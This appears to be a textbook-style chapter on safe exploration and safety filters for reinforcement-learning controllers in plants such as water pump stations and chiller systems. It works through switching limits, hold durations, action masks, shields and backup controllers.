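New evidence is also necessary after a pump overhaul, or when a new electricity tariff makes pumping cheaper at hours the operators used to avoid. Nobody should create an emergency to collect data, so rare failures should be handled with a simulator and rules written by specialists. For ordinary schedules, the owner can permit trials on the real pumps if each trial lasts a whole run.

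## Exploring by holding actions for longer

A trial that lasts a whole pump run needs a rule that sets its length. In 2020, Dabney and colleagues supplied one by changing epsilon-greedy exploration as little as possible. Their method, temporally extended epsilon-greedy, works like this:

1. While no trial is under way, take the action with the highest Q-value with probability 1 − ε.
2. Otherwise start a trial by drawing one action uniformly at random and a number of steps *n*.
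3. Hold that action for *n* steps, regardless of the Q-values, then return to step 1.

The printed pseudo-code holds the action for *n* + 1 steps instead of *n*, because the countdown begins after the first step. With one-minute steps the extra step hardly matters, but with hourly steps a two-hour trial would last three hours.

The durations come from a zeta distribution with exponent 2:

$$z(n) = \frac{6}{\pi^2}\cdot\frac{1}{n^2}, \qquad n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

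Most of the sampled durations are short and a few are extremely long. Some ecologists describe foraging animals as making many short moves and an occasional long one in a single direction. Dabney and colleagues chose the distribution after testing three kinds on a chain of states where larger rewards lie further along. The learner almost never reached the larger rewards with short durations, and it had hardly any time left to use what it had found when durations were drawn uniformly from a very wide range.

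On 57 Atari games, holding actions for longer raised the median score of the learning program R2D2 from 16.4 to 17.8 times the human level. Its average shortfall from the human score fell from 10.2% to 7.7%, counting games where it matched or beat people as zero. Using a novelty bonus instead reduced the median to 11.1. A second program, Rainbow, gained much less over ordinary epsilon-greedy, with a median of 2.30 against 2.26. These figures are averages of only three training runs for R2D2 and five for Rainbow, so the Rainbow difference could easily be chance.

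The method assumes that an action has roughly the same effect everywhere. When Dabney and colleagues shuffled the meaning of the actions from place to place in a test problem, the method lost its advantage over epsilon-greedy. A pump station meets this assumption well, since turning the pumps off lowers the tank at any level. Dabney and colleagues also mention that random draws cause drift if many actions do the same thing, and this is more of a problem for a pump station. Four of the five Worms actions run a pump, so random holds would mostly fill the tank. In the earlier example, where the pumps deliver 1,000 cubic metres an hour and the town draws 600, the controller would have to draw "all off" 40% of the time to cancel the drift.

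### Why the durations need a cap

The average duration under this distribution is infinite:

$$\mathbb{E}[n] = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\cdot\frac{6}{\pi^2 n^2} = \frac{6}{\pi^2}\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n} = \infty$$

Beyond 10 steps, each tenfold increase in the maximum duration adds about 1.4 steps to the average. Dabney and colleagues therefore capped durations at 10,000 steps, or 100 for Rainbow. Although 10,000 steps pass quickly in a video game, they last almost seven days at one step a minute.

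The unmodified distribution produces mostly trials that are too short for the motors, and occasionally one that is too long for the tank. About 61% of trials last a single minute, and only 1% last an hour or more. But with ε at 0.1 and the 10,000-step cap, a trial with all pumps off would last six hours or longer about once a month. At a net outflow of 800 cubic metres an hour, the Worms tank would fall from 6 m to its 3 m floor in six hours.

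Capping each trial at two hours protects the tank but does little to reduce motor wear. If the controller shortens every longer sampled duration to two hours, the average trial lasts under four minutes and the station still makes about 170 action changes a day, compared with 219 under ordinary epsilon-greedy. To reduce wear further, the designer must also raise the minimum duration and start far fewer trials.

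The zeta distribution's long tail is useful when nobody knows how long an action must last to have an effect, but waterworks designers usually do know. If a pump must run for at least one hour and the tank can tolerate at most two hours of pumping, they can sample a duration between 60 and 120 minutes instead of using the zeta distribution.

Hu, Weng and Ban (2024), in *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that using one fixed distribution of hold lengths throughout training can produce a worse policy on tasks that need small, frequent corrections. Their method makes the controller more likely to repeat its last action in unfamiliar states, and less likely as those states become familiar. On a 51 × 51 grid, it reached more squares in the same time than holding actions for lengths drawn from a zeta distribution did.

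On a plant, this rule could be dangerous near a limit. Suppose the pumps are off and the tank falls to 3.2 m, a level the controller has rarely seen. Because the level is unfamiliar, the controller is more likely to repeat "all off" just when it should start a pump. The more useful part of the idea is making repeats less frequent as training proceeds, which a designer can do by reducing the number of trials each month.

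### How many trials a switching allowance buys

A trial usually takes two action changes, one to begin it and one to end it, so an owner who allows two extra action changes a day is allowing one trial a day. The owner should state this allowance in switches, because turning NP2 off and on again takes two switches, but replacing it with NP3 and then changing back takes four. A trial can also lead to further switching, because the policy may start an extra pump run afterwards to restore the level.

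Each trial also moves the tank. Assume the town draws 800 cubic metres an hour while all the pumps are off. A two-hour trial then removes 1,600 cubic metres, which lowers the Worms tank by 1 m. It must start at 4 m or higher to stay above the 3 m floor. In general, with *T* in hours and levels in metres:

$$h_{\text{start}} \;\ge\; 3 + \frac{800\,T}{1600} = 3 + 0.5\,T$$

The table divides two hours of daily trial time into different numbers of trials, assuming that the tank recovers between them.

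| Trials per day | Length of each | Extra action changes | Fall in level per trial | Lowest starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 min | 240 | 0.8 cm | 3.01 m |
| 8 | 15 min | 16 | 12.5 cm | 3.13 m |
| 4 | 30 min | 8 | 25 cm | 3.25 m |
| 2 | 1 h | 4 | 50 cm | 3.50 m |
| 1 | 2 h | 2 | 1 m | 4.00 m |

Holding each action for twice as long halves the number of action changes but doubles the fall in the tank's level. A designer who considers only the number of switches will therefore push the tank towards its limits.

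The starting levels in the table leave no margin. If only half of the stated volume is available, the two-hour trial lowers the tank by 2 m and must start at 5 m or above. The tank also needs enough water for the period after the trial. In the earlier morning-peak example, the level fell by 75 cm even with NP1 running throughout, so a trial that ends as that peak begins must leave at least 3.75 m in the tank and start at 4.75 m or above.

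An action can also be held until the tank level has changed by a set amount, instead of for a fixed time. *Simultaneously Updating All Persistence Values in Reinforcement Learning* (Sabbioni, Al Daire and colleagues, 2022) describes a method by Park, Kim and Kim that repeats an action until the state has moved a set distance. If that distance were 50 cm, a trial with the pumps off would last an hour at the assumed outflow and half an hour if the town drew twice as much. This makes the tank safer on hot days, when demand is higher, but ending a trial early may conflict with a minimum off-time. A safety filter must be able to cut a trial short under either rule.

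With only one trial a day, choosing trials at random is wasteful. Twelve two-hour windows and four alternatives to the policy's usual action make 48 combinations. A fixed list covers them all in 48 days, whereas random draws take about 214 days on average. Random starting times can also use too much of the allowance. If ε is set so that trials start once a day on average, about a quarter of days will have two or more. It is better to schedule exactly one trial per day and skip it when the tank is too low or too full.

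### Gearbox fatigue against falls

Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues at TU Delft found a similar conflict in a simulated walking robot in *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* (2017). They measured the number of falls and the fatigue in the gearboxes, where the teeth strike each other whenever they cross the small gap between them. Wear was a concern because the physical robot's gearboxes could survive only five minutes of learning from scratch.

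The robot chose among seven motor voltages about 30 times a second. One method, Previous Action-Dependent Action (PADA), only let it keep its current voltage or move to a neighbouring one. This greatly reduced gearbox fatigue, but the robot fell often, perhaps because it could not react quickly when it stumbled. Another method added Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, which drifts gradually and so pushes in one direction for a while. This method achieved the highest total reward and caused the most falls.

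Like the tank calculation, the comparison shows that gentler or more persistent actions can carry a system further from safety. It doesn't show how large the effect would be at a waterworks, because a walking robot can fall within a second and a large tank takes hours to drain. Koryakovskiy and colleagues also tuned several of the methods for the highest reward, so other settings might have caused less damage.

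Despite this conflict, a method can reduce both kinds of damage. One of the study's four new methods, which also used noise that changed gradually, caused less fatigue and fewer falls than epsilon-greedy and earned more reward. Epsilon-greedy switches so much that a designer can probably reduce wear a good deal before the larger excursions become a problem.

PADA does not apply to an on/off pump, but it suits a transformer's tap changer. Limiting each command to a change of one position would prevent a random draw from moving the tap changer through 32 steps at once.

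### A longer fixed interval

The simplest alternative is to have the controller choose actions less often. Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues (2020) call this *action persistence* in *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. With a persistence of *k*, the controller repeats each chosen action for *k* basic steps before choosing again, both in trials and in ordinary operation.

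Epsilon-greedy exploration then changes actions far less often. With ε at 0.1, hourly decisions, and a usual action that stays the same all day, the Worms station would make about 3.6 action changes a day instead of 219. With two-hour decisions it would make 1.8, which is within the daily budget of two. Hourly decisions also enforce a 60-minute minimum on-time, but they don't enforce the daily budget, because the controller could still change pumps 24 times a day.

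Holding actions for longer gives the controller less control. A policy that can act every minute can always copy one that acts every hour, so the best hourly policy can't outperform the best minute-by-minute policy. Metelli and colleagues prove a bound on this loss in performance, assuming that similar states and actions have similar results. The bound is larger for systems that change faster. A longer interval can still improve the policy that the controller actually learns, because each action has a larger and more visible effect. Their tests show both effects. In the table, higher scores are better, and each column gives the number of steps the controller held each action.

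| Task | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 169.9 | 176.5 | 239.5 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Driving a weak car out of a valley | −111.1 | −103.6 | −97.2 | −93.6 | −92.4 | −136.7 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −116.7 | −113.1 | −153.8 | −283.1 | −364.3 | −377.2 |

Lengthening the interval can make control fail abruptly. On the pole task, holding each action for four steps gave the best score, but holding it for eight made the controller useless. On the car task, control still worked at intervals of up to 32 steps.

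For a tank, the designer can estimate the loss before training. At a net flow of 800 cubic metres an hour in either direction, hourly decisions need a 50 cm margin at both ends of the permitted range. The controller can then choose freely between filling and emptying only from 3.5 m to 9.5 m, which is 6 m of the permitted 7 m. This is acceptable at Worms. In the small 7 m tank from the first section, the same flow would change the level by 20 m in an hour, so hourly decisions are impossible there.

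Metelli and colleagues' learning method can also compare intervals using data recorded at the shortest one. It repeats an update that assumes the same action continues, and looks for the best action only once every *k* rounds. One-minute records could therefore support policies for 15-, 30- and 60-minute intervals without new trials. The Worms records should suit the update that assumes the action continues, because the operators rarely changed the action, but they are of little use for runs that the operators never tried.

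The designer must also adjust the discount factor. If γ is 0.99 for a one-minute interval, it should be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, for a one-hour interval. Leaving it at 0.99 would make the planning horizon 60 times longer. That may well be better for a tank with a daily cycle, but it changes the objective, so comparing the two controllers would no longer isolate the effect of the interval.

A fixed interval suits a slow plant whose devices all need similar run times, but it works poorly if it makes the controller wait an hour to respond to a burst main.

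### A policy that chooses the duration

A controller can instead choose how long to hold each action. *When to Sense and Control?* (Treven, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy that outputs both an action and a duration between a set minimum and maximum. The state includes the time remaining, and each decision may carry a penalty. Standard learning algorithms can then solve the problem without modification.

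On a simulated pendulum, a penalty of 0.1 per decision reduced the number of decisions from 200 to 24. The policy held the motor at full torque for long periods to swing the pendulum up, then made short corrections to balance it at the top. In another version, Treven and colleagues allowed only five decisions, and the policy still completed the task. In a greenhouse simulation, the number of decisions fell sharply with no effect on performance. The policy generally acted more often when there were more random disturbances.

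A controller that chooses NP2 for two hours and then chooses it again has made two decisions but no switch. For a pump station, the penalty should therefore depend on the previous action, which the method allows.

The minimum duration protects the motors even before the policy has learned anything. Suppose an untrained policy at Worms picks actions at random and durations uniformly between one and four hours. On average, it makes 9.6 decisions a day, resulting in about 7.7 action changes and 12 switches, compared with 1,843 switches if it picked a random action every minute. Twelve is still above the operators' maximum of eight, but the tank level is now the greater concern, because keeping all pumps off for four hours lowers it by 2 m.

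Treven and colleagues' policy also receives no new measurements until the hold ends. This makes sense when each measurement is a medical examination or a crop inspection. A waterworks already reads its tank level every minute, so its controller should keep reading it during a hold and be able to end the hold early.

Sabbioni and colleagues learn a separate Q-value for every combination of state, action and duration, and use each trial to update many of them. A two-hour run of NP3 contains 7,260 runs of 1 to 120 minutes, counting every possible start and end minute. The learner updates its estimates for all of these durations, and updates those for longer durations by combining the observed part with existing estimates. This is valuable when the owner allows only one trial a day. But the 7,260 runs all come from the same afternoon with the same demand, so they are far weaker evidence than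 7,260 separate trials.

They also prove that the ideal value of an action never increases with the duration of its first hold. A controller that ignores wear therefore gains nothing from longer holds once it has learned the task perfectly. Treven and colleagues likewise expect the policy to act as often as possible unless frequent action is discouraged. In both methods, lasting protection for the equipment requires a switching penalty, a limit on the number of switches or a minimum hold duration.

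Learned durations suit plants where the right run length varies. At Worms, filling before the daily peak might need a run of several hours, while a small afternoon correction might need only one hour.

### Separate decisions for switching and set-points

Many plants have machines that should switch rarely and settings that can change often. A chiller, for example, should run for hours at a time, but its controller can adjust the target water temperature every few minutes. A *hierarchical* controller splits these decisions between two policies that work at different speeds.

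*Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) tested this arrangement on a simulated cooling plant with two chillers. The high-level policy turns chillers on and off. When it chooses to keep the present setting, it hands over to the low-level policy for between five minutes and four hours. The low-level policy adjusts the temperature set-points every five minutes and takes as input how much of the plan it has to cover.

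Wong and colleagues wanted to run one chiller at a time and switch every few hours to share the work. They compared the hierarchy with three standard learning algorithms that controlled everything through a single policy. Two of them, DDPG and D4PG, left one or both chillers on for the whole 12-hour test and so failed to share the work. The third, DMPO, kept the temperature within limits but switched the chillers every five minutes. The hierarchy ran each chiller for a few hours at a time and used 10% less energy than DMPO and 17% less than a rule-based controller.

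DMPO nevertheless earned a higher reward than the hierarchy. The reward gave up to 30 points per step for equal use of the two chillers, but at most 4 for saving power. It measured equal use from the start of each episode, so a controller that ran one chiller for the first four hours earned no equal-use points during that time, while one that alternated every five minutes began earning them almost immediately. The Worms reward has a similar flaw, because its running-time term favours early swaps to fresher pumps. Measuring balance over a week would remove much of the incentive to switch early.

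DDPG and D4PG would both get perfect scores on an acceptance test that only counted switches, even though their policies were wasteful and did not do what the operators wanted.

The hierarchy does not guarantee long runs, because the high-level policy can choose periods as short as five minutes. Only the learned policy and the energy needed to start a chiller made short periods less likely. A controller of this kind that is trained on real machines should therefore have its shortest period raised to the required dwell time. Wong and colleagues also tried a fixed hourly schedule for the high-level policy. This kept the chillers from cycling rapidly, but the policy sometimes turned both chillers off and let the building get too warm.

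Wong and colleagues also trained the controllers on just 28 simulated days, to imitate training at a plant with no simulator. The hierarchy again gave the best balance of few temperature violations, long off periods and low power use. These results cover only the controllers' behavior after training, not how often the chillers switched during the 28 days. The researchers had not yet tested the method in a real facility.

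A hierarchy is a good choice for a station with variable-speed pumps, where a high-level policy could decide which pumps run and a low-level policy could set their speeds. The speed of the Worms pumps can't be adjusted, so a low-level policy would be unnecessary there.

### Choosing among ready-made controllers

An owner may already have several acceptable controllers, such as one for cheap night-time electricity and another for hot weather. The learning problem is then only to choose among them. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, provide a method with a mathematical guarantee and a compulsory dwell time. After each step, it does the following:

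1. Work out the effect of the latest disturbance from the observed change in the plant.
2. Replay that disturbance for every candidate and calculate what each would have cost if it had been in charge from the start.
3. Give each candidate a probability that shrinks exponentially with its total cost so far.
4. Keep the present choice as often as the new probabilities allow, and otherwise draw a candidate whose probability has risen.
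5. Carry out a change only if the present controller has run for at least the dwell time τ.

The replay in step 2 lets the method learn about all the candidates while running only one, so it needs no trials to compare them. At Worms, the main disturbance is the town's water use. The station measures this, so a simulator could replay each day with every candidate, as long as the choice of pump has little effect on how much water people use.

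The dwell time is necessary because switching can destabilise a plant even if every candidate is stable on its own. After a change of controller, a deviation may first grow by a factor of up to κ before it shrinks by a factor of ρ at each step. The controller must stay in place long enough for the shrinking to win:

$$\kappa\rho^{\tau} < 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \tau > \frac{\log \kappa}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

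In the paper's example, κ is 5.2 and ρ is 0.78, so the dwell time must be more than 6.6 steps, and Nakamura and colleagues use 7. When they designed costs that encouraged rapid switching between two of the four candidates, removing the dwell time led to much larger deviations and higher costs.

The theorem guarantees only that deviations in the plant's condition stay below some fixed number, which may be larger than the owner would accept. With the example's values and disturbances of at most 0.2, the formula gives a bound of about 289, compared with 4.7 for a single controller without switching. Doubling the dwell time to 14 steps reduces the bound for switching to about 34. Deviations in the simulations were small, but the theorem can't guarantee the 3 m floor that an owner might need.

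The second guarantee concerns cost. The expected extra cost, compared with the best single candidate in hindsight, grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{T\log N}$$

for *T* steps and *N* candidates. If the method runs four times as long, the bound on the total extra cost doubles, so the average per step halves. The bound on the expected number of changes follows the same pattern. But the comparison is only with the candidates themselves, so the method will not discover a pumping schedule that none of them contains.

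Both guarantees depend on demanding assumptions. The owner must know how the plant responds, observe its full state, and have an upper limit on the disturbances. The cost guarantee also requires that the disturbances do not react to the controller's choices and that the owner can calculate every candidate's cost after each step. When the owner can see only the running controller's cost, earlier methods have a weaker guarantee, with extra cost that grows roughly as *T*^(2/3). Nakamura and colleagues mention another 2026 method, by Xu, that can take actions other than the candidates' own, but its guarantee covers only linear systems with convex costs.

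Pump stations also violate the assumption that each candidate's output changes gradually with the state, because a controller that starts a pump at 4 m jumps from off to on. A further assumption is that the effect of the starting conditions fades under each candidate. But if two tanks start at different levels and follow the same fixed timetable, the difference between their levels stays about the same, changing only through small differences in pump flow. The method could still be useful at Worms, but its theorems would not apply there without further work.

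The dwell time limits how often the controller changes, not how often the pumps switch. A candidate controller that must stay in place for a week could still start NP2 every few minutes. Each candidate therefore has to keep within the switching limits on its own, and the pump timers must keep running when one controller replaces another.

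## Blocking actions that would break a limit

A learned policy may propose a switch while a pump's timer is still running. An *action mask* prevents this by listing the actions that the controller may take at each step. A Q-network with a mask chooses the permitted action with the highest Q-value. A policy that outputs probabilities first gives each action a score, so setting a forbidden action's score to minus infinity reduces its probability to zero. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this method for a spacecraft choosing its next viewpoint. If a policy at Worms gives NP2 60%, "all off" 30% and NP1 10%, and the mask forbids "all off", the probabilities become 86% for NP2 and 14% for NP1.

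A mask can enforce a switching limit exactly, without a model of the plant, because the limit depends only on the controller's own record of past switches. A daily limit on the number of switches needs one further check, so that the controller doesn't use its last switch to stop the only running pump.

To enforce a state limit, the mask also has to predict the tank level that would follow each action, so it can be no more reliable than the model used for the prediction.

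*Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) distinguishes masking from *shielding*. A mask removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses, while a shield corrects the policy's choice afterward, and only if it would break a rule. A shield doesn't need access to the policy's internals, so a utility can install it as a separate unit and keep it when the policy changes.

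### Random trials from the permitted actions only

*Don't do it* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2022) applies the same idea to epsilon-greedy exploration. Its safe epsilon-greedy algorithm has two versions. "Guided exploration" draws random actions only from those that pass a set of safety rules, but doesn't check the actions with the highest Q-value. "Full guidance" checks those too and replaces any that fail with a random safe action. A plant needs full guidance because, at ε = 0.1, guided exploration would leave 90% of decisions unchecked.

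Nikonova and colleagues tested the method on video games. In one, the player crosses a road without hitting a car. An ordinary learner that lost a point for each collision did no better than the learners with safety rules.

If no action passes the rules, the algorithm picks at random from all actions. This gap matters more on a plant than in a game, and a pump station should have a fixed response for that case.

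Masks also change how much exploration a given ε produces. Suppose every action at Worms, including "all off", must last at least 60 minutes, and NP2 has the highest Q-value all day. With ε at 0.1, the station would make about 22 action changes and 38 switches a day, compared with 219 and 381 without the mask. But each random departure from NP2 would last an hour, so departures would take up 47% of the day instead of 8%. The designer therefore has to reduce ε too. At ε = 0.001 with the mask, the station would make about one hour-long trial a day.

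### When a timer makes a stop unsafe

Masks that check each limit separately can still let the plant reach a state where it must break one of them. Suppose the Worms tank is at 3.2 m and NP2 is running. If the pumps were switched off, the town's demand of 800 cubic metres an hour would lower the level by 50 cm an hour, and the tank would reach its 3 m floor in 24 minutes.

Suppose a stopped pump must stay off for 30 minutes and no other pump is available. Stopping NP2 at 3.2 m is then unsafe, because the level would fall by 25 cm before it could restart. A mask that checks only one minute ahead would permit the stop, because the level would still be 3.19 m. The lowest safe level for stopping is 3.25 m. This is the same rule as for a trial with the pumps off, with the minimum off-time in place of the length of the trial.

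A state is *recoverable* if the controller can still stay within every limit from there. Whether it can therefore depends on the timers as well as the tank level. At 3.2 m with NP2 running, the station can recover by leaving NP2 on. The station can also recover if NP2 is off with 10 minutes left on its timer, because the level will fall only to 3.12 m. With 25 minutes left, the level will drop just below 3 m whatever the controller does.

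Longer dwell times shrink the set of recoverable states from both ends. A pump that raises the level by 50 cm an hour and must run for at least an hour must not start above 9.5 m. With minimum on- and off-times of four hours, it could start only below 8 m and stop only above 5 m. At seven hours, both limits would meet at 6.5 m. The small MathWorks tank would run dry within 30 minutes at the same outflow, so its pump could never stop safely with these minimum off-times.

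The 3.25 m figure also depends on NP2's output exceeding demand once it restarts. If the 30-minute stop ended just as the morning peak in the earlier example began, the level would have to be at least 4 m when the stop started.

Chen and colleagues calculate a similar threshold for their cold store. The second compressor may stay off only while the stored cooling *x* satisfies

$$x \ge \frac{q_{\text{in}}^{\max} - q_1^{\max}}{\rho}$$

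where the numerator is the largest heat load in one minute minus what the first compressor can remove, and ρ is the fraction of stored cooling that survives a minute. Looking one minute ahead is enough, because the second compressor has no minimum off-time and the two together can handle the largest load. If the second compressor had to stay off for 30 minutes after each stop, the store would need enough cooling for 30 such minutes plus the losses. With ρ at 0.99, that is about 35 times the published threshold.

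### Which rule gives way

Even a careful filter will sometimes meet a burst main or a failed pump, and then a wear rule and a state limit may conflict. The owner should decide in advance which one gives way. A reasonable order for a waterworks is:

| Priority | Kind of rule | Examples | What may override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Protective lock-out | Motor overheating trip, dry-running protection, isolation for maintenance | Nothing in the control system |
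| 2 | State limit | 3 m floor, overflow level | A lock-out |
| 3 | Wear rule | Minimum run time, daily switching budget | A lock-out or a state limit |
| 4 | The policy's choice | Cheaper pumping, a planned trial | Any of the above |

A minimum off-time can belong to the first or the third kind. If the owner chose 30 minutes to spread wear over the years, one early restart uses up a little motor life, which is better than letting the tank run low. If the windings are already at their temperature limit, the same restart could destroy the motor and leave the town without the pump for weeks. The filter has no way to distinguish these cases if it is given only the number 30, so an engineer has to label each rule.

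The plant model that the filter uses for its predictions must include lock-outs. If a relay blocks the motor from starting for 30 minutes, a start command during that time will have no effect, and a plan that depends on that command will fail.

The filter should assume in its predictions that it will keep the wear rules, and break them only when something unexpected happens. Otherwise the policy could stop NP2 at 3.05 m every day and rely on the filter to restart it early, breaking a wear rule each time. Each override should also raise an alarm and suspend exploration.

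### Shields computed from a discrete model

The recoverable states can be worked out in advance if the plant has few enough of them:

1. Divide the states into cells, each with a range of tank levels, an action and a timer value.
2. Mark every cell that breaks a limit.
3. Mark every other cell from which each permitted action could lead to a marked cell.
4. Repeat step 3 until it marks nothing new.

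The unmarked cells are recoverable. During operation, the shield allows an action only if every cell it could lead to is unmarked. With levels between 3 m and 10 m in centimetre steps, five actions and a 60-minute timer, the Worms model would have about 210,000 cells, which an ordinary computer can handle.

A safe model has to round each fall in the level up, because rounding to the nearest centimetre can hide a fall entirely. With the pumps off, the level falls by 0.83 cm a minute. If demand were half as high, it would fall by 0.42 cm, which would round to zero. Rounding up counts 0.83 cm as 1 cm, so over a 30-minute stop the model would predict a fall of 30 cm instead of 25 cm, and the shield would block stopping below 3.30 m instead of 3.25 m. Smaller cells reduce this extra margin but increase the computation.

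*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) combines such a shield with Q-learning and epsilon-greedy exploration. The shield permits an action only if it keeps the aircraft within its hard limits for one step and leads to a state classified as feasible in the discrete model. The controller also searches for its next action near the previous one, which avoids large jumps in the commands. If the aircraft still breaks a hard physical limit, the simulation returns it to a fixed safe state. A pump station cannot be reset this way, so it needs a backup for errors in the model.

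### The nearest safe action

Shields with many cells become impractical when a controller adjusts several continuous settings, such as fan speeds and temperatures. A common alternative is to replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - \tilde a\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad c_j(s,a) \le 0 \ \text{ for every limit } j$$

Here *ã* is the proposed action, and each *c_j* is positive when the model predicts that the action would break limit *j*. If the predicted quantity changes in a straight line with the action, a single limit has a simple solution. Let *g* hold the change in the quantity per unit of each setting, and let *e* be the predicted excess over the limit. Then

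$$a_{\text{safe}} = \tilde a - \frac{\max(e,0)}{g\cdot g}\;g$$

Suppose a server room is on course to reach 33°C and its limit is 32°C. Raising the supply air temperature by 1°C raises the room temperature by 1°C, and each extra kilogram of air per second lowers it by 0.5°C. Then *g* = (1, −0.5), *g·g* is 1.25, and the correction lowers the supply temperature by 0.8°C and raises the airflow by 0.4 kg per second. Together these changes lower the room temperature by 1°C, which brings it to the limit.

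The result depends on the units, because a change of one degree counts the same as a change of one kilogram per second when finding the "nearest" action. The method also fails if the straight-line model is inaccurate. Distance means little for on/off pumps, since NP1 is no nearer to NP2 than to NP4 in any useful sense, so the filter can instead take the permitted action with the highest Q-value.

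A *barrier function* adds a limit on how quickly the plant may approach its boundary. It is a function *b* of the state that is positive inside the limits and zero at the boundary, and every action must satisfy

$$b(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,b(s_t)$$

with α between 0 and 1. For the tank, *b* could be the height above 3 m. With α at 0.02 per minute, the margin may shrink by at most 2% each minute, so the pumps may be off only while the level is above 3.42 m. With α at 0.1, they could stop at 3.08 m, and a 30-minute off-time would then take the tank to 2.83 m.

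The barrier therefore has to include the timer. If *m* is the number of minutes until a pump can run, a suitable function is *b* = *h* − 3 − *m*/120. During a stop, *h* and *m*/120 fall at the same rate, so *b* stays constant. But the stop itself lowers *b* by 25 cm at once, so the gradual rule with a small α may forbid a safe stop. Requiring only *b* ≥ 0 gives the correct limit of 3.25 m.

### Predictive filters and backup controllers

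A *predictive filter* tests whether a path to safety remains after the proposed action. At each step it does the following:

1. Predict the state that the proposed action would lead to.
2. From there, search for a sequence of permitted actions that keeps every limit and ends in a state that the plant can hold safely.
3. If such a sequence exists, carry out the proposed action and store the sequence.
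4. If not, carry out the next action of the sequence stored one step earlier.

Step 4 makes the method dependable because the filter already has a tested plan before it allows any risk. The guarantee holds only if errors in the model and the forecast stay within known bounds and the search allows for the worst case within those bounds.

Checking only the expected path doesn't show how likely an action is to break a limit. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* found a spacecraft manoeuvre with a 62% probability of breaking its clearance limit, which a pass-or-fail test of the planned path can't show. Similarly, if the forecast lowest level in a tank is exactly the 3 m minimum, and forecast errors are as likely to be high as low, half of such plans will break the limit.

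Searching every sequence would also take too long, because choosing one of five actions each minute for 60 minutes gives about 10⁴² sequences. With a *backup controller*, a trusted simple rule, the filter only has to check one. It checks whether the backup could stay within every limit if it took over after the proposed action. For Worms, the backup could be "start the largest available pump as soon as its timer allows, and run it until the tank reaches 5 m".

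The backup must also take over before the plant breaks a limit. *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) describes the *simplex* arrangement as one in which the safe controller takes over from the learned policy only once the plant reaches an unsafe state. Each takeover therefore happens after at least one violation.

Filters can cause the wear they should prevent. Suppose a filter starts NP2 whenever the level falls below 3.25 m and returns control to the policy as soon as the level is back above it, while the policy always chooses "all off". The level then moves up and down by less than a centimetre, and NP2 can start 30 times an hour. The backup should keep control until the level has clearly recovered, and its commands should pass through the same timers as the policy's.

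The table summarises what each kind of filter requires.

| Filter | Model needed | Condition for the guarantee | If no safe action exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer mask | None | The switching record is complete | Apply the order of priority |
| Discrete shield | Every possible next cell for each action | The plant starts in a recoverable cell and never moves beyond the predicted cells | The model has failed, so a backup must act |
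| Nearest safe action or barrier | Effect of each setting on the limited quantity | Errors fit within the margin, and the limit accounts for later steps | The calculation has no solution, so a backup must act |
| Predictive filter | Several steps ahead, with a bounded forecast | Errors stay within the bounds, and each plan ends safely | Continue the stored plan |
| Backup controller | A test of when to hand over | The backup can recover from every state in which it takes over | The backup acts anyway and raises an alarm |

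### A reserve that keeps the backup available

*Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of empty action sets for rooftop water tanks. In its case study, the buildings are 75 m high and the tanks hold 80 cubic metres in total. Every hour, the controller decides how much water to pump up. Its objective is to reduce carbon emissions and costs while keeping the stored volume near the nominal 40 cubic metres.

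The method calculates what a trusted backup would have done with the same water consumption, and tracks the level of this imaginary tank. Each hour adds a risk, such as the squared distance from 40 cubic metres. The learner's total risk may exceed the backup's by at most a fraction λ:

$$R_h \le (1+\lambda)\,R_h^{\text{backup}} \quad\text{at every hour } h$$

Checking this rule one hour at a time can leave the learner with no permitted action. Suppose λ is 0.5, the backup's total risk is 100, and the learner has used its full allowance of 150. In the next hour, the imaginary tank is at 40 cubic metres and adds no risk, but the real tank is at 43 and adds 9. The learner's total rises to 159 while its allowance stays at 150, and no choice of pumping can undo that.

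Yang and colleagues therefore add a reserve that grows with the difference between the two tanks:

$$R_h + q_h\,\big(x_{h+1} - x_{h+1}^{\text{backup}}\big)^2 \le (1+\lambda)\,R_h^{\text{backup}}$$

They prove that if the learner follows this rule from the start, the backup's action is always permitted. The rule needs no demand forecast because both tanks lose the same amount of water, so consumption cancels out of the difference.

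The reserve is strictest early in the day. With squared distance as the risk and the smallest constants the proof allows, *q* equals (1 + 1/λ) times the number of hours left. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the backup adds 20 points of risk an hour. After the first hour, the real tank may differ from the imaginary one by only 0.38 cubic metres. After 20 hours, it may differ by about 4 cubic metres if the learner's total risk until then equals the backup's.

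The proof covers every possible sequence of demand, but it limits the total deviation only relative to the backup, so the guarantee is weak if the backup performs poorly. It also doesn't limit the deviation in any single hour, so the owner would need a separate check to enforce a fixed floor such as 3 m. Yang and colleagues report lower carbon emissions and costs than traditional controllers. However, their controller can pump any amount in an hour, whereas the Worms pumps allow only a few combinations.

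### Filters in a simulated energy system

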